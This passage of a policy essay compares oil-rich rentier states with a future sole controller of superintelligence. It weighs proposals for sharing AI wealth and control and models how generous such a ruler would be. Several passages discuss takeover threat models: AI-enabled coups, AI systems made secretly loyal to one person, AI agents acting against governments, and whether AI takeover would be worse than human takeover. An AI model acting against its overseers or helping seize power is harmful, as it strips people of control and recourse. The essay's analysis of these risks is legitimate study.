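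Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine say one sign that the curse is taking hold will be government revenue that looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Congo. But life differs so much among those three countries that a government's sources of revenue cannot show how it treats its people. Falling spending on schools and clinics would be a better sign.

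### Can people still threaten the government?

If Eibl and Hertog are right about Oman, people can make a ruler share wealth by threatening his hold on power. Drago and Laine give three objections to relying on such threats. The ruler would still have an incentive to neglect his people, even if fear outweighed that incentive for a time. He could return to repression after buying off the opposition. AI would also help him detect nearly every serious threat, while cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

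The record only partly supports the worry about a return to repression. Oman kept its clinics for decades after the rebels lost, and the UAE combines generous benefits with close surveillance, so a ruler who represses people may go on paying them. But rulers keep paying partly because a cut could give scattered opponents a reason to unite. If AI made it impossible to organise, rulers would lose this reason to keep paying. The objection about surveillance and drones is therefore the most important of the three. It is also the hardest to check, because no oil ruler has been able to detect every plot.

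Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is "likely a necessary precondition" for breaking the curse. Qatar and Kuwait are counterexamples if breaking it means that people live well, but the claim fits the evidence much better if breaking it means that rulers cannot withdraw the benefits at will. Kuwait's government took citizenship from tens of thousands of people after the emir closed parliament. Venezuela's history suggests that democracy may not be enough. Drago and Laine do not think it would be, because they expect AI to weaken democratic institutions too.

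### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't assume a greedy ruler. They think governments serve people partly because of elections, but perhaps more because governments can't function without people's cooperation. Ministries would adopt AI because it is faster and cheaper, and governments that refused would fall behind rival states. Citizens could gradually lose influence while crime fell and public services improved.

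Kulveit and colleagues start with taxes. They argue that a government living on AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens productive or to listen to them, and they cite rentier states as an example. But the oil states give this part of the argument only weak support. In Ross's estimate, taxes accounted for only a small part of oil's effect on democracy, and Saudi Arabia has raised taxes sharply without giving citizens any more say.

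The evidence about soldiers is better. A government cannot badly mistreat the groups from which it recruits soldiers and police, because those forces might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits.

Some oil rulers have already found ways around the first limit. Bahrain kept Shia citizens out of its security forces and recruited Sunnis from abroad, and Obiang used Moroccan guards. Both governments still depended on people willing to fight for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators also depend on supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. A dictator would no longer need those supporters if AI that obeyed him did their jobs.

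Officials also limit a government by using their own judgement, building independent power bases or objecting on principle. An AI system under firm control would do none of these things. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI came to write and interpret the law, people might need its help to understand their own rights.

Gulf governments, however, still employ citizens whose work they hardly need. In Kuwait, most citizens with jobs work for the state. Drago and Laine predict that people will not get paid once nobody needs their labour, but these governments pay citizens for political reasons. Whether that would continue depends again on whether the public could still cause trouble.

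Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Drago and Laine tend to treat the two as one. Most Gulf citizens are closer to the first condition and most Equatorial Guineans to the second. The oil states are therefore stronger evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor.

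### Is AI enough like oil?

Oil can sit in the ground for decades and still be worth selling, but an AI model loses value whenever a rival releases a better or cheaper one. Suppose a company charges 100 for AI work that costs it 20, earning 80 in rent. If a rival offers the same work for 25, the company has to match that price and its rent falls to 5. If it instead spends 75 on a new model to stay ahead, it also has only 5 left, so in either case a government that taxed the company would have little to hand out.

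This objection need not defeat Drago and Laine's argument, which requires only that revenue stop depending on workers. They also think competition would make things worse, because a state that used its AI taxes to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that spent the money on AI. That worry is reasonable, but it describes a government under constant pressure from rivals, which makes the comparison with rulers living comfortably on rent less useful.

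Another objection is that the owners of AI may not be able to control it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents could hack the government or act against it, and they would not feel the loyalty these regimes try to inspire. Automation would also leave many citizens redundant and angry. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen governments, but only "if successfully controlled", so the disagreement is largely about whether AI can be controlled. Bahrain's government survived the anger of a large share of its citizens, which suggests that anger alone would not bring down a government with reliable forces.

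Drago and Laine take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously and make averting catastrophe the first part of their programme. They oppose putting AI under one central authority to do this, because they think it would bring on the curse. They prefer defences such as better cybersecurity, along with research into keeping AI under control.

Owners of land, energy, factories and computing power should also keep some bargaining power, because AI needs what they own. Drago and Laine accept this, but they expect these owners to be among the few who benefit. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are less certain who will benefit. They write that people with the remaining scarce skills may capture most of the gains if bottlenecks such as legal limits on building factories persist, but that the gains may go to whoever owns the data centres if AI removes the bottlenecks.

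Kuwait's pearl merchants had bargaining power because their ruler needed their money, and around 1910 they made him back down over taxes. Oil ended that need for later rulers. An AI state would still need chips and electricity, so the owners of those might keep their influence for longer. But the merchants mostly bargained for themselves, and a future in which several large owners check one another could still leave everyone else without a say.

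Drago and Laine dispute the most hopeful reply, that AI will make goods so cheap that even slightly generous rulers would keep everyone comfortable. They argue that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that people without power cannot make the generosity last. The example of Equatorial Guinea supports their argument, since basic clinics would have cost only a small part of its oil rents. They are just as wary of trusting a single benevolent controller, because nobody could correct one who turned out to be corrupt.

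### Sharing the income

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill for use. The tax would be a percentage of what the company charges, such as 10 per cent. It would apply to sales to final users but not to businesses that use AI to make something else. The country where people use the AI would collect it, even if the computers were abroad. Cloud companies would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count from outside, they would apply a standard rate, and if that failed they would inspect the model.

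Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* criticises a related proposal to tax computing power and use the money for a basic income. It argues that supporters and opponents of such taxes both make overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. That is a fair reason not to set a tax rate now, but it isn't an argument against working out how governments could collect the tax if they needed it.

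Other proposals would give the public shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants each major AI company to put half of its stock into a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated putting 5 per cent of his company into a fund that would pay both the government and citizens, according to Werd I/O's *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. The post calls this a bad bargain, arguing that 5 per cent would be far too little to cover the damage from AI unless the companies' promises are hype.

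Stanford objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that all such plans leave the shares with the government and do not say how citizens would receive any money. This is unfair to the version of Altman's plan that pays citizens dividends. But how citizens would receive money is a good question to ask of any public fund, as Saudi Arabia's fund shows.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that a government with large stakes in AI companies would hesitate to restrain them, and favours taxing them instead. The post cites the Norwegian wealth fund's holdings in oil companies and argues that Norway's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. But that fund invests only abroad. Norway's income from its own oil comes mostly from taxes, and the rest from assets the state owns directly. A government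 that relied on taxing AI profits could therefore be just as reluctant to reduce those profits.

Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* models a universal basic income (UBI) on Alaska's oil dividend. Alaska's politicians have repeatedly paid smaller dividends than the old formula would have produced, but voters can remove them. Where citizens lack that power, a dividend could make them more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments lose their economic leverage over the state, which also gains leverage over them. Some Kuwaitis have already experienced this, losing their benefits along with their citizenship.

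### Sharing the control

Some recent proposals would give people computing power instead of money. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes Altman as now favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks fears that private schemes of this kind would make people dependent on companies, and prefers public legislation and progressive taxes.

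Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* suggests a "Token Floor". The US Treasury would buy AI use in bulk, and people would get a monthly allowance to spend with any certified provider. They wouldn't have to depend on one company, but the government could still cut the allowance, much as a Gulf government could end free electricity. Public computing reserves do even less to share control. California's proposed CalCompute, which Nagar and Eaves (2025) describe, would serve startups and researchers.

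Owning AI assets would give people more than access to AI does. Tech Policy Press' *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost It at Compute* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants everyone to be able to direct superintelligence but does not discuss who owns the computers. A handful of companies reportedly own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. One way to spread ownership is "universal basic capital", in which the government would give each person assets, such as shares in AI companies, and might restrict their sale. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* compares this with welfare services and sovereign wealth funds. A person with a few votes would have little control over a company, but the government would have to seize their shares to stop their income, which is more drastic than cutting a payment.

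Drago and Laine want each person to have AI agents that follow the person's wishes and earn them money. The state would tax this income, so it would again have a reason to want its citizens to prosper. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. The plan works best while people still contribute local knowledge or good judgement. Once AI can supply those too, companies will have less reason to pay for anyone's personal agent.

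Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sharing wealth may not last, because a government can later withhold it. They suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to others. Citizens could then withhold their portions, as workers can now go on strike. If citizens held keys to 40 per cent of a country's AI chips and half of those citizens withheld their portions, a fifth of the country's AI capacity would stop.

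Most people would probably lease their share to a company and collect the payment. Kuwaitis did something similar when they sold the share allotments reserved for them, and Gulf sponsors do it when they lend their names to foreign businesses. Those arrangements brought citizens money but no power over their rulers. A strike would require many people to act together, which is what Gulf governments have worked hardest to prevent.

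The keys could also lose their value as the technology advanced. If the country built nine times as many new chips as it already had and gave citizens keys to none of them, the share of chips citizens held keys to would fall from 40 per cent to 4. To prevent this, citizens would need a right to part of each new data centre, and a court or an army willing to enforce it.

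## Where the cases do and do not fit a sole controller

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A sole controller is one person or small group whose orders a superintelligence obeys and whom nobody else can overrule. No oil ruler has been that secure. The table lists eight conditions that shaped the oil states, and its last column shows what a ruler would have more reason to share if that condition disappeared.

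| Condition | Example | Would it hold for a sole controller? | Its absence favours sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised threats | Oman built schools while its rulers feared a revolution | Probably not, if AI can detect and defeat them | Neither |
| Need for soldiers and officials | Bahrain's rulers relied on loyal police and troops | No, once AI and robots do these jobs | Neither |
| A family or coalition to satisfy | Saudi princes drew stipends and ran ministries | Only inside a small controlling group | Neither |
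| Foreign buyers and protectors | Britain pressed for development in Oman | Not if the controller dominates every country | Neither |
| Oil that will run out | Kuwait saved for future generations | No, though land and energy stay limited | Wealth |
| Succession | Qaboos replaced his father | Unclear | Neither |
| Limited rent per head | Bahrain could afford less than the UAE | No, if output grows enormously | Wealth |
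| Institutions that came first | Norway had a parliament before oil | No, because nobody can overrule the controller | Neither |

None of these changes gives a ruler a new reason to share power. Some rows are less clear than they look. Foreign protectors also helped autocrats, as Saudi Arabia and the UAE did in Bahrain, but a ruler with a superintelligence would not need their help. A ruler whose income will never run out has less reason to hoard, but he will also never need taxpayers again.

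Succession is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. Omanis got schools only after Sultan Said's son deposed him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests that coup leaders could hold power indefinitely by having AI pursue their goals far into the future. If Said had been able to do this, Omanis might never have got schools.

### People the ruler could do without

AI that obeyed one person could end a dictator's dependence on his supporters, as Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford AI strategy group Forethought, argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

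Forethought adds that the ruler could then replace even the allies who helped him take over, and that strikes might achieve nothing because AI would do the strikers' jobs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model implies that a ruler who needed no supporters would have no reason to spend on anyone.

A ruler who needs no one else would emerge only at the end of a process that could take years. Until robots had replaced the last soldiers and engineers, he would still need people, and the oil states would be a much better guide to his behaviour. Forethought also expects pressure to make military and government AI follow the law as well as leaders' orders.

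A small group would differ from a single ruler because its members could threaten one another. Davidson warns that someone running an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to himself, so the other members would have good reason to insist on checks. Under those checks, five people might share power quite fairly while everyone else had none. Senior Saudi princes divided the ministries among themselves for decades, without giving other Saudis a vote, before one prince took over.

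There is an economic argument that even a ruler who cares nothing for people would spare them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes it about an AI that rules for its own ends, but the logic would apply equally to a human. The ruler can seize everything people have, or tax them and leave them enough to keep working. Taxing is better for him if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

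where *S* is what he gets by seizing everything in the first year, *s* is what he can take in each later year from people who have lost the incentive to produce, and *T* is the yearly tax. The weight he puts on next year's income compared with this year's is *δ*, which lies between 0 and 1. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, he taxes as long as *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough.

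The argument depends on people producing something the ruler wants. Thompson thinks they would, because even an AI that was better at everything might have more valuable uses for its computing power than routine work. That may hold for a while, but a ruler who could build robots more cheaply than he could feed people would not need their work. If they still owned land he wanted, *T* and *s* would both be zero, and the condition would require *δ* to be at least 1. That is impossible, so he would do best by taking the land, however patient he was.

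Thompson also finds that people fare better when they can flee to a rival ruler, as Kuwait's pearl merchants did, but nobody could flee a controller who ruled the whole world.

### A ruler who cares a little

If nobody can threaten the ruler or offer him anything, what he gives depends on what he wants. A simple model, which is only an illustration, helps to separate his generosity from his wealth. Suppose he gives away a share *s* of everything the world produces, keeps the rest, and chooses *s* to maximise

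ln(1 − *s*) + *a* ln(*s*)

(Here *s* has a different meaning from Thompson's.) The first term is his satisfaction from what he keeps. The second is his satisfaction from what everyone else gets, and *a* is how much he cares about it. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of an income adds the same satisfaction, so a second million adds less than the first.

At the best choice, giving away slightly more would cost him exactly as much satisfaction as it brought him. That happens when 1/(1 − *s*) = *a*/*s*, which gives

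*s* = *a* / (1 + *a*)

Suppose *a* is 0.01, so the controller cares very little about others and gives away just under 1 per cent of what the world produces. If the world produces $10¹⁷ a year, several hundred times what it does now, and has 10¹⁰ people, each of them receives about $99,000 a year. If *a* is 0, they receive nothing. He has no reason to give people a political voice in either case, because he is already secure and gets no satisfaction from their votes.

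The $99,000 is due far more to how much the controller has than to his generosity. He gives away the same share however much there is, so with Equatorial Guinea's $8,000 of rent per head he would give each person $79. Poverty under a stingy oil ruler is therefore weak evidence that people would be poor under an equally stingy controller of superintelligence.

But the result is very sensitive to *a*. Because of the logarithm, a ruler who cares at all gives something, but if *a* is one in a million, each person gets $10 a year. Nobody knows what *a* would be for whoever ended up in this position, and the oil states are weak evidence of it because their rulers had other reasons to pay.

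### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that the ruler values each extra dollar he keeps less than the one before. But he might have a project, such as filling space with computers or monuments, where he values the last dollar spent as much as the first. Then the amount he gives away stops growing with the economy. If he gave away $1 trillion when the world produced $100 trillion, he would still give away $1 trillion, or $100 for each of ten billion people, when it produced $100,000 trillion.

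Competition for resources could also raise the cost of living. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Wiblin in 2025 that the frightening phase might come late, after a long period of luxury, when a growing machine economy began to run short of land or energy. If prices rose a hundredfold, $99,000 would buy what $990 buys now. A sole controller would face less of this pressure than the competing governments Duvenaud has in mind, because he could set land aside for people without a rival gaining from it, but he would have to want to. Duvenaud imagines a society that comes to see a family as selfish for keeping an acre of land, because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. A ruler could reach that view for what he thought were good moral reasons.

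A ruler who enjoys being richer than everyone else gives away less. If he puts a weight *b* on the gap between the logarithm of his income and the logarithm of each other person's income, the share he gives away becomes (*a* − *b*)/(1 + *a*). Each person's income falls to about $49,500 if *b* is half of *a*, and they get nothing if *b* is at least as large as *a*. A ruler who wanted admiration might give more, but he could also order people to admire him.

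Spite is worse than indifference. A spiteful ruler has a negative *a*, so he gives nothing, and he might also spend some of his own share on hurting people. The model leaves out that spending, so the real worst outcome could be worse than the model's.

A sole controller who thought people had a right to govern themselves would have to weigh that belief against what voters might take from him. If he expected them to take half of the output, and *a* is 0.01, he would have to value their self-government about 93 times as much as he values doubling everyone's income. If a constitution limited them to a tenth of output, that figure would fall to about 10 times, and each person would still receive $1 million a year. A ruler with moral qualms is thus much more likely to grant people a limited political voice than full control. But even a limited voice is secure only if the superintelligence would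 refuse his order to abolish it.

Fear of successors could give a ruler a selfish reason to build institutions. He might, for instance, want a constitution that protected his family and his projects after his death. In the Gulf, however, worries about succession have tended to concentrate power. Kuwait's emir, for example, named his heir without the vote that the constitution required. A sole controller could also do without such institutions by ordering the superintelligence to carry out his wishes after he died.

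The best time to agree to share power may be before anyone has secured it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that two rivals racing to build superintelligence should each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. They could therefore agree in advance that the winner will share, but the winner loses that incentive once the race is over. Similarly, nearly everyone within a country might now support rules against one person seizing control, but the likely winners will resist such rules as they realise they are likely to win. An agreement would also have to survive the winner's attempts to escape it, which Kuwait's constitution failed to do in 2024.

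### Who would take control?

An average person might have a fairly generous *a*, but Davidson doubts that an average person would seize power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that those willing to take over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). He also argues that humans are more likely than AI to be cruel out of revenge or sadism. Human rulers could also make disastrous mistakes that a cleverer AI would avoid, though taking AI advice might prevent them. Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

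The selection effect could be strong even if few people are cruel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a hundred is cruel, that half of cruel people would seize total power if they could, and that 2 per cent of everyone else would. Among 1,000 people with the opportunity, about 5 cruel people and 20 others would take it, so a fifth of the rulers would be cruel. The real proportion depends on how control comes about, because a president whose powers grew during an emergency is a different sort of person from someone who stole a model from a laboratory. A decent person might also seize control to stop somebody worse.

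How a ruler seized power is a poor guide to his generosity. Qaboos and Obiang both overthrew relatives, but only Qaboos built a welfare state. Qaboos was not necessarily kinder, because he also had reason to fear a revolution.

Davidson's own counterargument is that people with dark triad traits often treat others badly because they gain by it. Someone who already rules the world and has more than he can use would gain much less from this, so he might behave better once he is secure.

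In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant argues that past conquerors were sometimes nice because they needed other people's cooperation, and that Hitler, without that need, might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. If that is right, a secure dictator would be less decent than past dictators, whose decency was already modest. Another participant replies that, beyond physical needs, people mostly want others to feel or behave in certain ways towards them, so a ruler would want other people around. That is a reason to keep people alive but not necessarily to treat them well, since a ruler might want to be feared rather than loved. The first participant also expects AI companions to become more appealing than human ones, in which case a ruler might not need people even for that.

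A third suggestion in the discussion is that dictators rarely care what happens far away, so life might be good wherever the ruler was not looking. This fits some past empires, whose rulers could not watch distant provinces closely. It is much less reassuring if the ruler's AI could watch everywhere, and many people have strong views about how strangers ought to live.

### Would abundance end the fighting?

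The hopeful view is that people have less reason to fight over wealth when there is enough to make everyone rich. Much past cruelty had a material purpose. Leopold II's agents terrorised people in the Congo into collecting rubber, but a ruler with robots would not need forced labour. A faction that already lived in luxury might also be less willing to risk it in a coup.

Abundance makes fighting less attractive only if people's wants level off quickly enough. In the model, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so abundance does not help at all. If two factions each hold half the world's wealth, the winner of a fight doubles its wealth, and doubling adds the same satisfaction whether the total is $1 trillion or $10¹⁷.

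Suppose instead that satisfaction equals 1 − $10,000/income. Doubling an income of $20,000 raises satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75. Doubling an income of $10 million raises it from 0.999 to 0.9995, a gain hardly worth a war. The behavior of people in rich countries is mixed evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth. One participant in the LessWrong discussion notes that these people keep striving for more long after meeting their basic needs, and share little of it with strangers. But few of them would risk their lives to double their income.

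Abundance does even less to settle conflicts over power, religion or how people should live. In 2011, some Emiratis petitioned for an elected council even though they lived in one of the richest rentier states.

Some optimists go further and think that complete security would improve a ruler's character, because he would have no rivals to fear and could get honest advice from a superintelligence instead of flattery from courtiers. No ruler has ever been in that position, so the idea is hard to test, but the closest evidence is discouraging. Kuwait's emirs conceded most to their parliament when Iraq threatened them, not when they were secure. Honest advice would help only a ruler who asked for it and was willing to hear that he was wrong.

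### Benefits he could take back

Suppose the sole controller pays everyone $99,000 a year. Unlike the ruler of an oil state, he would not have to fear that cutting these payments would cause unrest. If he came to care a hundredth as much about people, so that *a* fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, each person's income would drop to about $1,000, and they could not prevent it.

A small yearly risk that the payments will end for good becomes large over a long reign. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the payments would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Oil rulers die, and their successors sometimes reverse their mistakes. A ruler who lived for centuries would have far longer to change his mind, and nobody could replace him if he made a bad decision.

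He could also withdraw benefits from only some people. If he gives away a fixed share of output, removing half the recipients doubles what the rest get, to $198,000. Duvenaud says in the interview with Wiblin that when people live on a fixed pot of basic income, each has a reason to argue that someone else's way of life deserves less, and the government has to decide who is right. He concedes that people would still have a common interest in making the pot larger. Kuwait's emir used a version of this argument to justify withdrawing citizenship. Other recipients might therefore welcome a purge as long as they kept their own benefits.

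An oil ruler can't make a very convincing binding promise to share wealth, because he or his heir can always replace the officials who pay the benefits. A sole controller might be able to order the superintelligence to keep paying and to ignore any later order to stop. If it would ignore such an order, people would have secure wealth without a vote. They would also have a small part of what political voice provides, since something would bind their ruler. But they would need a way to check that he had given the original order and left no hidden exception, and they couldn't change the terms if the promise turned out to be badly designed.

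### What people would lose if the money never stopped

Even payments that never ended would leave people dependent on someone else's goodwill. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit to explain why that matters. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the dominating party to take the other's interests into account. People who live well because a benevolent dictator leaves them alone are therefore still unfree, because he could change his mind.

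Sparrow writes about a friendly superintelligence that rules humanity and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Pettit developed the idea of domination to describe relations between people, so it applies at least as well to a human ruler whose AI nobody can resist. Citizens of a democracy can contest the laws that interfere with them and, as a last resort, overthrow the government, but nobody could overthrow a sole controller.

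Domination also changes how people behave. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people who live at a superior's mercy to pander to him and to struggle to plan, because they have to guess how he will react. The self-censorship that Human Rights Watch describes in the UAE is a mild example, and it exists alongside generous benefits.

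Someone could accept all this and still choose the money. Most Equatorial Guineans now have neither wealth nor political influence, and $99,000 a year would transform their lives. Millions of foreigners choose to work in Gulf states that will never let them vote. But they can usually go home if the arrangement turns bad, and many had little political influence at home either. Their choice shows that people will accept political exclusion for income temporarily, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept it permanently, for their children as well, with nowhere else to go.

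People would also lose any say in how the ruler spent the 99 per cent of the world's output that he keeps in the model. He might use it to cure diseases or settle other planets, or he might create vast numbers of new minds and treat them cruelly. If the public found this monstrous, they could protest if he allowed it, but they could not make him stop, however well he paid them.
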